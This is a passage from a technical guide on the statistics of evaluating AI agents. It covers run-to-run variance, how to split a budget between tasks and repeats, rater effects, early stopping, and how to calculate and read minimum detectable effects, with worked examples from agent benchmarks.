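Results on individual tasks varied much more between runs than the total score did. DeepSWE-Preview, a model trained for software work, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt with one of the scaffolds. Over five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, which leaves about 37% with mixed results. Two runs on the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case, both runs began with the same 93 tokens before the wording diverged. In one run the model then searched a single file and put its change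 in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

Results in these tests still varied between passes at zero temperature, which in theory should make a model repeat itself exactly. For one agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Miller advises against the setting even where it does make a model consistent. Suppose an agent's chances of success across tasks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and zero temperature turns every chance above one half into certain success and every other into certain failure. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run then estimates performance on the wider population of tasks no more precisely than before, and repeating it no longer improves the estimate.

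Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many passes a comparison of two agents needs for 80% power at the 5% significance level:

passes per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gap)²

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes nine passes, or runs, per agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. For two agents, that means 9,000 or 36,000 task attempts. At the June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 a pass, the smaller study would cost about $13,000 to $17,000 and the larger about $51,000 to $67,000.

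The formula treats the standard deviation as known. An evaluator who has made only one pass with each agent cannot estimate it and has to borrow a figure from elsewhere. The 1.5-point figure comes from open models that solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. An agent that solved nearly all of them would vary less, because x(1 − x) is small when x is close to 1.

The counts of nine and 36 passes also apply only to these 500 tasks, because the standard deviation leaves out the variance between tasks. For DeepSWE-Preview, that variance was about half of the total. If a second agent's chances of success varied as much across tasks and had a correlation of 0.5 with the first agent's, the estimated gap between the agents across the wider population of tasks would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, even after unlimited passes. A true gap of 2 points would then be only 1.3 standard errors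 from zero. The correlation is probably higher between two versions of one agent, and at 0.9 the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points.

On a small benchmark, even the fixed-task error is large. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. With the same variance, one pass through 20 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(500/20) = 7.5 points. The uniform success chances in the running example imply 9.1 points, so the example may slightly exaggerate the noise from repeated runs. Still, an agent that scored 50% on one pass through the 20 tasks could easily score 40% or 60% on the next with no change in its abilities.

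### When few tasks bear on the question

The number of tasks in a benchmark can also overstate the sample size for a particular claim. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Its suite has 228 tasks, but only five take 16 hours or longer, so only five are directly relevant to a claim about how agents handle work that takes a person two days.

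METR fits a curve to success across tasks of all lengths, so shorter tasks contribute to the estimate. But if an agent solves nearly every one-hour task, its results on those tasks give little information about the length at which its success rate falls to one half. The estimate then depends on the few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, one run on each of 228 tasks gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, and one run on each of five tasks gives 22 points. Unlimited repeat runs on the five tasks would reduce the error only to 13 points, because they would still be a sample of just five long tasks.

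The same check applies to any subgroup. If four of the 20 tasks in the running example involve statistics, a statement about the agents' statistical ability has a sample size of four tasks, not 20 tasks or 80 runs.

### When the same few experts grade everything

So far, a program has decided whether each run succeeded. When experts grade the work instead, they differ in how strict they are, and the evaluator has to count them too. A simple model of one grade on a 100-point scale is

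grade = overall average + quality of the run + leniency of the rater + remaining disagreement

Suppose that R raters each grade the same N runs, each on a different task. The average grade then has the variance

variance = quality variance / N + leniency variance / R + disagreement variance / (N × R)

The average includes N different values for quality, so adding runs reduces the variance from quality. It includes only R different values for leniency, because the same raters grade every run. If the three available raters are all lenient, grading more runs won't make their grades less generous. As N grows, the other two terms shrink towards zero and the variance approaches the leniency variance divided by R, which only adding raters can reduce.

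In a crossed design, every rater grades every run, while in a nested design, each rater grades a separate set of runs. An earlier example had three experts who could grade ten research reports each. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points for report quality, 8 for rater leniency and 10 for the remaining disagreement.

| Raters | Reports | Arrangement | Standard error of the average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
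| 3 | 10 | crossed: all three read every report | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 30 | nested: each reads 10 different reports | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 3,000 | nested: each reads 1,000 different reports | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 30 | nested: each reads one report | 4.3 points |

For the same 30 readings, the nested arrangement gives a more precise average because it covers more reports. However, the evaluator can't easily tell a strict rater from one who received poor reports, because no two raters read the same work. Including a few reports that everyone reads helps with this. But three experts who read 3,000 reports still give a less precise average than 30 experts who read one each.

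Leniency matters less in a comparison if every rater grades both agents, because a strict rater then lowers both scores equally. Suppose there are four raters, and their leniency has a standard deviation of 8 points. If two grade agent A and the other two grade agent B, differences in leniency alone give the gap between the agents' scores a standard error of √(64/2 + 64/2), or 8 points. If all four grade both agents in equal proportions, those differences cancel, but each rater's preference for one agent's style of work still affects the gap. If this preference typically shifts a rater's gap by 4 points, the standard error is at least 4/√4, or 2 points.

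As with tasks, the floor depends on the estimand. The rater term stays in if the three experts represent the judgement of their profession, but drops out if the question is only what these three think of the work, because their leniency is then part of the answer. A language model grader counts as one rater in this respect, and running it repeatedly averages out its random variation but not any consistent bias towards a certain style.

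### How many judgments a preference study needs

Experts often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade each one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examines how many such judgments a comparison needs. The margin δ is the share of judgments that favour one model, minus one half. For 90% power at the 5% level, a study needs about 2.63/δ² independent judgments, not counting ties.

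Lee applied this to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 usable judgments, the median margin was 0.32, which takes 26 judgments to detect. Six of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median was 0.072, meaning that about 57% of judgments favoured the better model, and detecting it takes 506 judgments. On MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were this close, and their median margin of 0.037 takes 1,878 judgments to detect. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to receive more judgments, so the typical pair in the sample may be easier to separate than the pairs developers most want to compare.

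By this formula, 30 expert judgments are enough only if about 80% of judgments favour the same agent. If every judgment compares a new pair of $300 runs, 506 judgments would require about $304,000 of runs, plus the experts' fees. Having several experts judge the same pair saves money on runs but brings back the problem of shared observations.

Lee also considers correlated judgments. For n judgments in a single group with correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the judgments were independent. However large n is, the group gives no more precision than 1/ρ independent judgments. A margin of 0.05 requires 1,051 independent judgments, so even a correlation of 0.001 makes that margin unattainable, because the limit is then 1,000.

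That calculation puts all the judgments in one group as a worst case. In the Chatbot Arena data, allowing for shared prompts made almost no difference because users rarely submitted the same prompt, but that check does not cover shared raters. The same algebra applies to raters if each rater's grades are treated as a group. In the example with three experts, leniency accounts for about 11% of the total variance, so unlimited grades from those three are equivalent to about 3/0.11, or roughly 26, reports each graded by a different expert.

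### Human baselines are samples too

Evaluators often compare an agent with people who attempted the same tasks, and the human score has its own sampling error. RE-Bench's human baseline has about ten expert attempts for each of its seven problems. Suppose a baseline of similar size were scored pass or fail, with 70 attempts by different people and a within-task variance of 1/6. The human success rate on those seven tasks would have a standard error of √((1/6)/70), or 4.9 points. Even if the evaluator ran the agent enough times to know its success rate exactly, the gap between the agent and the experts would be uncertain by almost 10 points either way.

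One person's attempts at several tasks are correlated, as are one rater's repeated grades. The human baseline also depends on whom the evaluator recruits, how well those people know the tools and how long they may work. A claim that an agent is "better than human experts" therefore refers to a population of people as well as a population of tasks, and a report should describe both.

For time horizons, variation among people affects the scale itself, because a task's length is the time people take to do it, or an estimate of that time. Suppose individual experts' times on a task typically differ from the average by a factor of two in either direction. The average of two experts' times (on a logarithmic scale) is then uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take a typical expert 10 hours or 26. Running the agent more times would not make the listed length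 more precise.

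## How to spend a fixed evaluation budget

An evaluator with $24,000 still has to decide how many tasks to use, how many times to repeat each one and how long a run may last. New tasks and repeated runs both reduce the standard error, so the choice between them depends on how much each costs and how much it reduces the error.

### The best number of repeats

Suppose a new task costs c_t to prepare and a run costs c_r. Testing one agent with K runs on each of n tasks then costs n(c_t + K c_r). Write B for the between-task variance and W for the within-task variance, so that the variance of the average score is (B + W/K)/n, as in the previous section. If the evaluator spends the whole budget, n equals the budget divided by (c_t + K c_r), and therefore

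variance = (B + W/K) × (c_t + K c_r) / budget

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which B c_t and W c_r don't depend on K. The term K B c_r grows with K, because money spent on repeats can't buy new tasks. The term W c_t / K shrinks, because repeats average out the luck of individual runs on tasks that were expensive to prepare. The sum of these two terms is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of repeats:

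K* = √[(c_t / c_r) × (W / B)]

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the same formula for coding problems.

For example, if a task costs $2,400 to prepare and a run costs $300, the cost ratio is 8. With the running example's values of 1/6 for W and 1/12 for B, the variance ratio is 2. The best number of repeats is then √(8 × 2) = 4. With $72,000, the options are:

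| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 24 | 8.3 points |
| 4 | 20 | 7.9 points |
| 8 | 15 | 8.3 points |
| 16 | 10 | 9.7 points |

Using half or twice the best number of repeats raises the standard error by only about 5%, so a rough estimate of the two ratios is usually good enough.

The variance ratio differs a lot between kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise website. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed or failed all five times. The variance ratio was only about 0.3, and even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by just 14%. At that ratio, K* rises above 1 once a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run. But the number of runs must be whole, so two runs per problem beat one only when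 a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which reduces the variation between repeats, and their models wrote each program in a single pass. Agents tend to vary more between repeats. The studies in the previous section imply variance ratios of about 0.5 for a small coding agent and 2.3 for agents doing data engineering. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that run-to-run noise made up about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores. The rest came from differences between configurations, so that figure can't be used directly in the formula.

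### When tasks are free

If the tasks already exist and cost nothing to use, c_t is zero and the variance rises with every repeat, so the best choice is one run on each of as many tasks as possible. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), which tests agents on rewritten versions of the same code, splits the variance in a way that shows why. Applied to tasks, the split is

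variance = B / number of tasks + W / total number of runs

The budget fixes the total number of runs, so the second term is the same however the evaluator distributes them, but the first term falls with each new task.

In the running example, $24,000 buys 40 runs for each agent. For a claim about the wider population of tasks, the three obvious plans give:

| Plan for each agent | Standard error of the gap |
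|---|---|
| 40 tasks × 1 run | 10.2 points |
| 20 tasks × 2 runs | 11.2 points |
| 10 tasks × 4 runs | 12.9 points |

Going from 10 tasks to 40 improves precision as much as a 60% larger budget would. But if the evaluator has to build the tasks, repeating runs can reduce error more than adding tasks. For the same total spending, two runs per agent on each task give a smaller error than one when a task costs more than $300 to prepare, and four give a smaller error than two when it costs more than $1,200. Tasks that take experts days to build, like those in ResearchGym, therefore justify several repeats.

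More repeats also make sense when the agents are two versions of the same system. If their success chances have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks instead of 0.5, the between-task variance of the gap is a fifth as large, and the best number of repeats is about 2.2 times as high (√5).

Once every available task has been used, repeating identical runs may still not be the best use of the remaining money. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to spend a fixed number of model calls on MMLU questions. Making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using all the questions first and then varying the wording of the prompt. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks makes the ranking of models more reliable, because a ranking from one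 benchmark might not hold on another, however many tasks it is based on. The proof assumes that the extra benchmarks are equally informative and cost nothing to set up, which is rarely true of agent benchmarks.

The evaluator can also repeat some tasks more than others. Repeating a task that the agent always solves or always fails adds no information. Neyman allocation, the best plan for a fixed set of tasks, gives each task runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, ran 19 of its 42 tasks once and repeated the other 23, for 111 runs in total. The overall score varied less than with three runs of every task, which takes 126 runs.

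Nobody knows each task's standard deviation beforehand. The JustRUA study had eight earlier rounds of results showing which tasks varied most. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) estimates the standard deviations from a pilot on every task. The pilot requires an average of at least two runs per task, and the evaluator has to pause before allocating the rest. At $300 per run, the pilot could use up most of the budget.

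### What one run per task cannot show

Running each task once can give an accurate score, but it doesn't show how accurate that score is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a benchmark with 880 tasks and five planned runs on each. They want to know the average result over all 4,400 runs but can afford only some of them.

Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 880 tasks once and the model solves 370, or 42%. The model might always solve those 370 tasks and never solve the others, so its score over all 4,400 runs would be exactly 42%. Or it might solve every task on exactly two of its five runs, so its score would be 40% and the other two points would be luck. A single run per task can't distinguish these cases. A confidence interval valid for both has to include both 40% and 42%, so it stays wide even if the estimate is exactly right.

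Repeating some of the tasks solves this problem. In the first case, two runs on the same task always give the same result, while in the second they differ 60% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random subset twice, choosing the subset before they see any results. The fewer differences they find between repeated runs, the narrower the interval they can report. If repeated runs always match and the evaluator repeats a constant share of the tasks, quadrupling the number of tasks reduces the interval to about a quarter of its width. Without repeats, the interval would only shrink to half its width.

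They tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for 16 configurations of models and settings. In 15 of the 16 configurations, 880 first runs and 220 repeats gave narrower intervals on average than 1,100 runs drawn at random from the full 4,400. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. Part of the improvement comes from covering every task, since random drawing leaves out about a quarter of them. The repeats also helped on their own. On the same sampled data, intervals that used the number of disagreements were less than half as wide, at the median, as intervals that ignored it.

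The method did much worse on agent records in which one observation could take up to two complete attempts, giving narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. It also needs many tasks. In constructed data where repeated runs always agreed and the evaluator repeated about a tenth of the tasks, a version of the method gave intervals that were 31% wider than random sampling's when there were 128 tasks and 34% narrower when there were 512. An evaluator with 20 or 40 tasks should not expect the LiveCodeBench result.

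The guarantee also covers only the planned runs on these particular tasks. For a claim about the wider population of tasks, Zhou and colleagues point out that one run per task is enough to estimate the uncertainty, because the variation in results across tasks already reflects both differences in task difficulty and chance variation between runs. Repeated runs are needed to separate these two sources of variation, and both the formula for K* and any claim about the fixed tasks require that separation.

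A small study can include a few repeats with little loss of precision. With 40 runs per agent, the evaluator could use 32 tasks and repeat eight of them, which gives a standard error of 10.8 points, compared with 10.2 for 40 tasks without repeats. The two agents together then provide 16 pairs of repeated runs. If about a third of the pairs disagree, as the running example assumes, the estimated disagreement rate has a standard error of 12 points. This is precise enough to tell a very consistent agent from an erratic one, but not much more.

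### How many tasks a decision takes

An evaluator who only wants to know which agent is better may not need to run the whole benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took completed results from public leaderboards, revealed the tasks in random order and checked when a partial run would have supported the same conclusion as the full one. A partial run was sufficient if, across the pairs of agents, wrong conclusions in either direction stayed at or below 5%, the tasks covered the benchmark's main groups (such as software projects) in at least 95% of cases, and no more than 25% of comparisons remained unresolved.

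If any lead makes an agent better, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps through code, and 25% on tau-bench, where they serve simulated customers. SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software faults, even 95%, the largest share Huang tested, was not enough.

On SWE-bench Verified, using a quarter of the tasks kept wrong conclusions rare, but only because the rule left 94% of the comparisons undecided. Reporting only the error rate would have made this look like a success.

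The required share of tasks also depends on how large a lead one agent needs to count as better. On SWE-bench Lite, 55% of the tasks was enough when the lead had to exceed 5 points, and 35% was enough when it had to exceed 10. Relaxing the coverage rule by one task per project made 75% enough even when any lead counted. On SWE-bench Verified, the requirement stayed at 90% for all three thresholds.

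Running the cheapest tasks first to save money worked badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set but never covered all the required groups. This approach missed the lead in four of the five comparisons where one agent truly led by more than 5 points.

Huang's percentages can make the requirements look smaller than they are. Fifteen percent of AppWorld is 88 tasks and a quarter of tau-bench is 70, so even the favourable cases needed more tasks than the 20 or 40 in the running example. The study also used finished records, so it doesn't show how well a partial run predicts performance on new tasks. An evaluator with a new benchmark can't know in advance whether it will behave like AppWorld or SWE-bench.

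### More runs or longer runs

An evaluator can also make each run cheaper by stopping the agent earlier. In the three-hour tasks that Li and colleagues tested, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending. If spending followed the same pattern in the running example, a one-hour limit would cut the price of a run from $300 to about $54, and $24,000 would buy about 440 runs. If tasks cost nothing and the variances stayed the same, the standard error of the gap would fall from 10.2 points to 4.3.

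But the study would then measure what the agents can do in one hour. In the same data, 42% of the successful runs reached a solution only after the first hour, and adding more one-hour runs would not reveal those successes. The limit would also affect the agents unequally. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of its 36 tasks within an hour, whereas Hunyuan hy4 would have dropped from fourth place with three hours to ninth with one.

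The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same problem with token limits when it tested frontier models under a range of limits on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic and healthcare tasks (*More compute, more capability*, 2026). About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the agent could use 10 million tokens or more. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity task that an agent completes 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

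A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. No model completed a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours with a limit below 30 million tokens. Among models released over the past year, the measured rate of progress was also about 60% higher with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large limit.

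A lower token limit therefore gives a more precise estimate, but of a different quantity. That is acceptable if the question is about agents working under such a limit, for example because a company would not pay for more, or if more tokens would make no difference. AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget on HealthBench, a test of medical answers where an agent gets little feedback to check its work against. If scores are still rising at the limit, they give only a lower bound on the most an agent can do.

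When evaluators are unsure which spending limit matters, a few long runs have an advantage over many short ones, because evaluators can read the results at lower limits from the same records. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 39 security challenges with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The model solved 86.4% within that limit and 76.1% for $0.80 or less. The agents did not know their spending limit. Agents that do know it might work differently under a tighter limit, and the longer records would not show this.

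### Running both agents on the same tasks

The running example already uses pairing, because both agents attempt the same tasks. For experiments with people, Lakens gives the saving as

participants when everyone does both conditions = participants in two separate groups × (1 − ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two conditions. The division by 2 reflects that each person provides two results. An evaluator who pays for every run doesn't get that part of the saving, since two agents on one task still need two runs. Pairing halves the number of tasks, which matters if they are expensive to build, but it reduces the number of runs only by the factor 1 − ρ.

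With one run per task, that reduction is modest. In the running example, the agents' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, but the result of each run also depends on luck, so their pass-or-fail results have a correlation of only 1/6. Pairing therefore requires a sixth fewer runs for the same precision or, with 40 runs per agent, reduces the standard error from 11.2 to 10.2 points.

The saving from pairing depends on a positive correlation between the paired results. Lakens also warns that a person's first condition can affect their results in the second. Agents avoid this if every run starts from a clean copy of the task, without files or memory from earlier runs. But pairing often isn't enough to separate similar systems. With paired results on 99 problems and five runs per problem, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

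### Partial credit

An agent that nearly finishes a task gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that does nothing. Partial credit, such as the share of hidden tests passed, captures more information from an expensive run. On the 30 tasks where agents had to rebuild a working program, the models Li and colleagues tested averaged 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit.

If partial scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and pass-or-fail scores have one of 50, partial scoring takes only 36% as many runs to reach the same standard error. But partial scoring can also shrink the gap between agents. If a pass is at least 95% of full credit, GPT-6 Astra passed 37 of all 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Their average partial scores were 0.69 and 0.67, a gap of about 2 points. Partial scores would therefore distinguish these two agents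 as well as pass-or-fail scores only if the task-by-task differences between the agents had a standard deviation less than a third as large.

Partial credit also measures something different from the share of tasks completed. An agent can pass 65% of the tests on every task without completing any of them, and a customer may have no use for a program that is two-thirds correct. The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours the agent they prefer.

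### Stopping early

An evaluator can save money by analysing the results in batches and stopping when the answer is clear. As the example of five unadjusted tests showed, repeated testing raises the false alarm rate unless the evaluator corrects for it. A group sequential design fixes the number of analyses in advance and uses a stricter significance threshold for each one. With two equally spaced analyses, a threshold of p < 0.029 at each keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

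Suppose the evaluator plans 40 tasks with one run per agent on each, and tests for a difference after 20 tasks and again after 40. If the observed gap after 20 tasks is at least 31 points, the study can stop there and save $12,000. With a true gap of 30 points, it would stop early a little less than half the time. Adding the early test raises the gap needed for significance after all 40 tasks from 20 to 22 points. Lakens notes that such a design can also stop early when the data rule out the smallest effect of interest.

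A sequential study must run its tasks in random order, since otherwise an easy first batch could decide the result. Studies that stop early for a large effect also tend to overestimate it, so the evaluator has to correct the estimate. A sequential study also takes longer than running everything at once, because each batch must finish before the next one starts.

Another approach is to stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, whichever agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that does this by monitoring the width of a Bayesian interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability, given the statistical model and the data. In nine tests on question-answering, mathematics and writing, each with about 2,000 planned trials, the software would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials. Its scores differed from those using all the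 trials by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

This rule controls the precision of each score but not the false alarm rate of a comparison between agents. It requires random order and assumes that the results within each group of trials are interchangeable. Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times its actual width and samples for longer.

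The savings were larger for continuous scores (93% to 97%) than for pass-or-fail scores (59% to 84%). Pilditch attributes this to each continuous score containing more information, although the two kinds of score came from different benchmarks. Even with early stopping, the pass-or-fail tests used between about 320 and 820 trials, so a study limited to 80 runs has much less room to cut.

### Choosing the error rates

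With a fixed sample size, an evaluator can miss fewer real differences by accepting more false alarms. Compromise power analysis does this for a chosen effect size. Lakens gives the example of a study with 50 people per group and an expected difference of half a standard deviation. At the usual 5% significance level, its power is 70%, so it would miss the difference 30% of the time. If false alarms and misses are equally serious, setting both rates to 14.9% raises the power to 85.1%.

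Suppose the evaluator spends the 80-run budget on 40 tasks, with one run per agent on each, and the smallest gap that matters is 15 points. At the 5% significance level, the study would miss that gap about 69% of the time. Setting the false alarm and miss rates equal makes each about 32%. A company that must choose an agent might accept this, but few readers would accept a general claim that one agent is better from a test with a 32% false alarm rate.

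The calculation also depends on the chosen effect size and on which error the evaluator judges to be worse. The evaluator has to justify both choices before seeing the data. If nobody needs to make a decision, there is little reason to accept such high error rates.

A one-sided test is a less drastic way to gain power. If the evaluator asks only whether the new agent is better than the old one, the gap needed for significance at the 5% level falls from 20 to about 17 points. However, the test can't support a claim that the new agent is worse, however badly it performs.

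## What a sensitivity power analysis calculates

In the running example, a $24,000 budget sets the sample at 20 tasks, with two runs per agent on each. The evaluator can still calculate how large a gap between the agents the study is likely to detect. A power calculation relates four quantities: the true effect size, the significance level, the power, and the standard error, which depends on the sample size and how much the results vary. Given any three, the evaluator can solve for the fourth.

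A sensitivity power analysis fixes the sample size and the significance level and calculates the power for each possible effect size. If the evaluator also fixes the power, usually at 80%, the result is a single effect size, the minimum detectable effect (MDE). Lakens recommends the analysis for studies with a capped budget and for data already collected for another purpose.

### The critical effect and the MDE

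Even if the two agents are equally good, sampling alone would produce some gap between their scores. If these possible gaps follow a normal distribution, 95% of them are within 1.96 standard errors of zero. A gap larger than that, in either direction, is therefore significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. This threshold is called the critical effect. The gap in the running example has a standard error of 11.2 points, so the critical effect is about 22 points.

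The 95% confidence interval also extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so its half-width is the same 22 points. An observed gap of exactly 22 points has an interval from 0 to 44 points.

If the true gap is 22 points, the estimates scatter evenly around 22 and half of them miss the threshold, so the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be far enough above the threshold for 80% of the estimates to exceed it. In a normal distribution, 80% of values are higher than the point 0.84 standard deviations below the average. The true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the critical effect:

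MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

In the running example, that is about 31 points. If the claim concerns only these 20 tasks, the standard error is 9.1 points, the critical effect is 18 and the MDE is 26.

Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, derives the multiple for evaluations of social programmes. He uses a one-sided test with a threshold of 1.65 standard errors, so his multiple is 1.65 + 0.84 = 2.49. If the estimated effect of a training programme on earnings has a standard error of $500, the MDE is about $1,250. Bloom likes the measure because it keeps the original units. A gap of 31 percentage points is easier to relate to a practical decision than the same gap in standard deviations, 0.63.

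An observed gap can be smaller than the MDE and still be significant. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* corrects the common belief that it can't. The MDE refers to the true effect, which nobody observes, while the test compares the estimate with the smaller critical effect. In the running example, an observed gap of 25 points would be significant even though it is 6 points below the MDE. MDRC's rule of thumb is that an estimate is significant if it is at least 70% of the MDE, which matches the ratio of 1.96 to 2.80.

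These multiples treat the standard error as known. When it is estimated from 20 tasks, the t distribution gives the multiplier of 2.09 mentioned earlier and raises 0.84 to about 0.86. The critical effect is then 23 points and the MDE is 33 points.

### Miller's formula

Miller gives a formula for the MDE that shows how tasks and repeated runs contribute to it:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n]

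Here n is the number of tasks, K_A and K_B are the runs per task for agents A and B, ω² is the between-task variance of the gap, and σ²_A and σ²_B are their within-task variances. The square root is the standard error of the gap in the wider population of tasks. In the running example, n is 20, each K is 2, ω² is 1/12 and both within-task variances are 1/6, which again gives 31 points.

Miller applies the formula to a benchmark with 198 questions. Increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces his MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing software agents, repeats these figures when it explains the MDE as a power calculation in reverse. The figures use a value of 1/9 for ω², which, as noted earlier, is an arithmetic slip. With the correct value of 1/12, the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so the additional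 answers help slightly more than Miller reports.

Even unlimited repeats could not bring that MDE below 5.7 points. Spreading the 3,960 runs from the ten-repeat version over 1,980 questions, with one run per model on each, would lower the MDE to 4.1 points.

For two separate groups of independent observations, the formula is simpler. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives it as

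MDE = 2.8 × σ × √(1/N_C + 1/N_T)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and N_C and N_T are the sizes of the control and treatment groups. The formula is easy to use but also easy to misapply, because the answer depends on what the evaluator counts as a group. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests whether emotional narratives change the decisions of language models, applies a version for proportions to 20 repeats per condition and reports an MDE of about 44 points. With the paper's approval rate of 35.4%, the formula actually gives 42.

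For its full set of 14,618 observations, the paper reports an MDE of 2.2 points in the text and 1.6 in a graph. The formula gives 2.2 if the observations are split equally between two conditions, and 1.6 if each condition has 14,618.

An evaluator can also use the MDE to compare designs before spending the money. Bloom calculates that splitting participants 60/40 between two groups instead of equally raises the MDE by only 2%, and splitting them 70/30 raises it by 9%. An evaluator who compares an expensive agent with a cheap one on separate tasks can therefore give the cheap agent more of the runs without losing much sensitivity, and spend the savings on more runs of both.

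### The power curve

The MDE is one point on a curve that gives the power for every true gap. To find the power for a gap of 15 points, for example, the evaluator imagines estimates scattered around 15 with a standard error of 11.2. The critical effect of 22 points is 0.62 standard errors higher, and about 27% of the estimates exceed it. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| True gap between the agents | Power, normal distribution | Power, t distribution |
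|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 7% |
| 10 points | 15% | 14% |
| 15 points | 27% | 25% |
| 20 points | 43% | 40% |
| 25 points | 61% | 56% |
| 30 points | 77% | 72% |
| 35 points | 88% | 84% |
| 40 points | 95% | 92% |

Some of these figures are a little lower than those given earlier for the plan with 40 different tasks per agent, because the earlier calculation let the variance shrink as the weaker agent's success rate fell, while this one keeps it constant.

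A study with this design and an MDE of 31 points would detect a gap of 20 points about two times in five, and would miss a gap of 35 points about one time in eight. A reader who sees only "MDE: 31 points" may wrongly conclude that the study can't detect smaller gaps and will reliably detect larger ones. The MDE also depends on the chosen power, and would be 36 points with 90% power and 40 with 95%. Lakens notes that a sensitivity power analysis has no clear cut-off, which is a reason to plot the whole curve.

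When the normal approximation holds, a statistically trained reader can recover the power curve from the standard error, which is the MDE divided by 2.80. Most readers won't do this, and it doesn't work for exact tests on a few runs, where power depends on how many successes the test requires.

### Calculations with similar names

An a-priori power analysis uses the same equation but solves for the sample size. An evaluator who wants 80% power for a gap of 15 points and keeps two runs per agent on each task needs 88 tasks. That is 352 runs, which cost about $105,600. The sensitivity power analysis takes the 20 tasks as given and solves for the gap, which is 31 points.

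Post-hoc power, also called observed power, is the power a study would have if the true effect equaled the observed one. If the agents in the running example scored 60% and 45%, the post-hoc power would be 27%. Although this number looks like an entry in the table above, it is calculated from the study's result and only restates the p-value. In a sensitivity power analysis, the evaluator chooses the effect sizes without using the observed gap.

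Where the effect size comes from matters more than when the calculation is done. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog recommends two calculations to do after a study. The first uses the data to estimate the standard error, then finds the power to detect an effect that matters to theory or policy. David McKenzie and Chris Woodruff did this for experiments on business training and found that most had low power to detect even a 25% or 50% increase in profits. The second calculates the MDE from the standard error the study achieved.

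The SWE-bench Verified tests by Bjarnason and colleagues show how the MDE differs from post-hoc power. At two temperature settings, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and 63.8% over ten passes each, with standard deviations across passes of 1.1 and 1.6 points. The standard error of the gap is √[(1.1² + 1.6²)/10], or about 0.6 points, and the MDE for these 500 tasks is about 1.7 points. Post-hoc power, calculated from the observed gap of 0.3 points, would be about 8%. The MDE shows that the study would probably have detected a 2-point effect, while the 8% only reflects how small the observed gap was.

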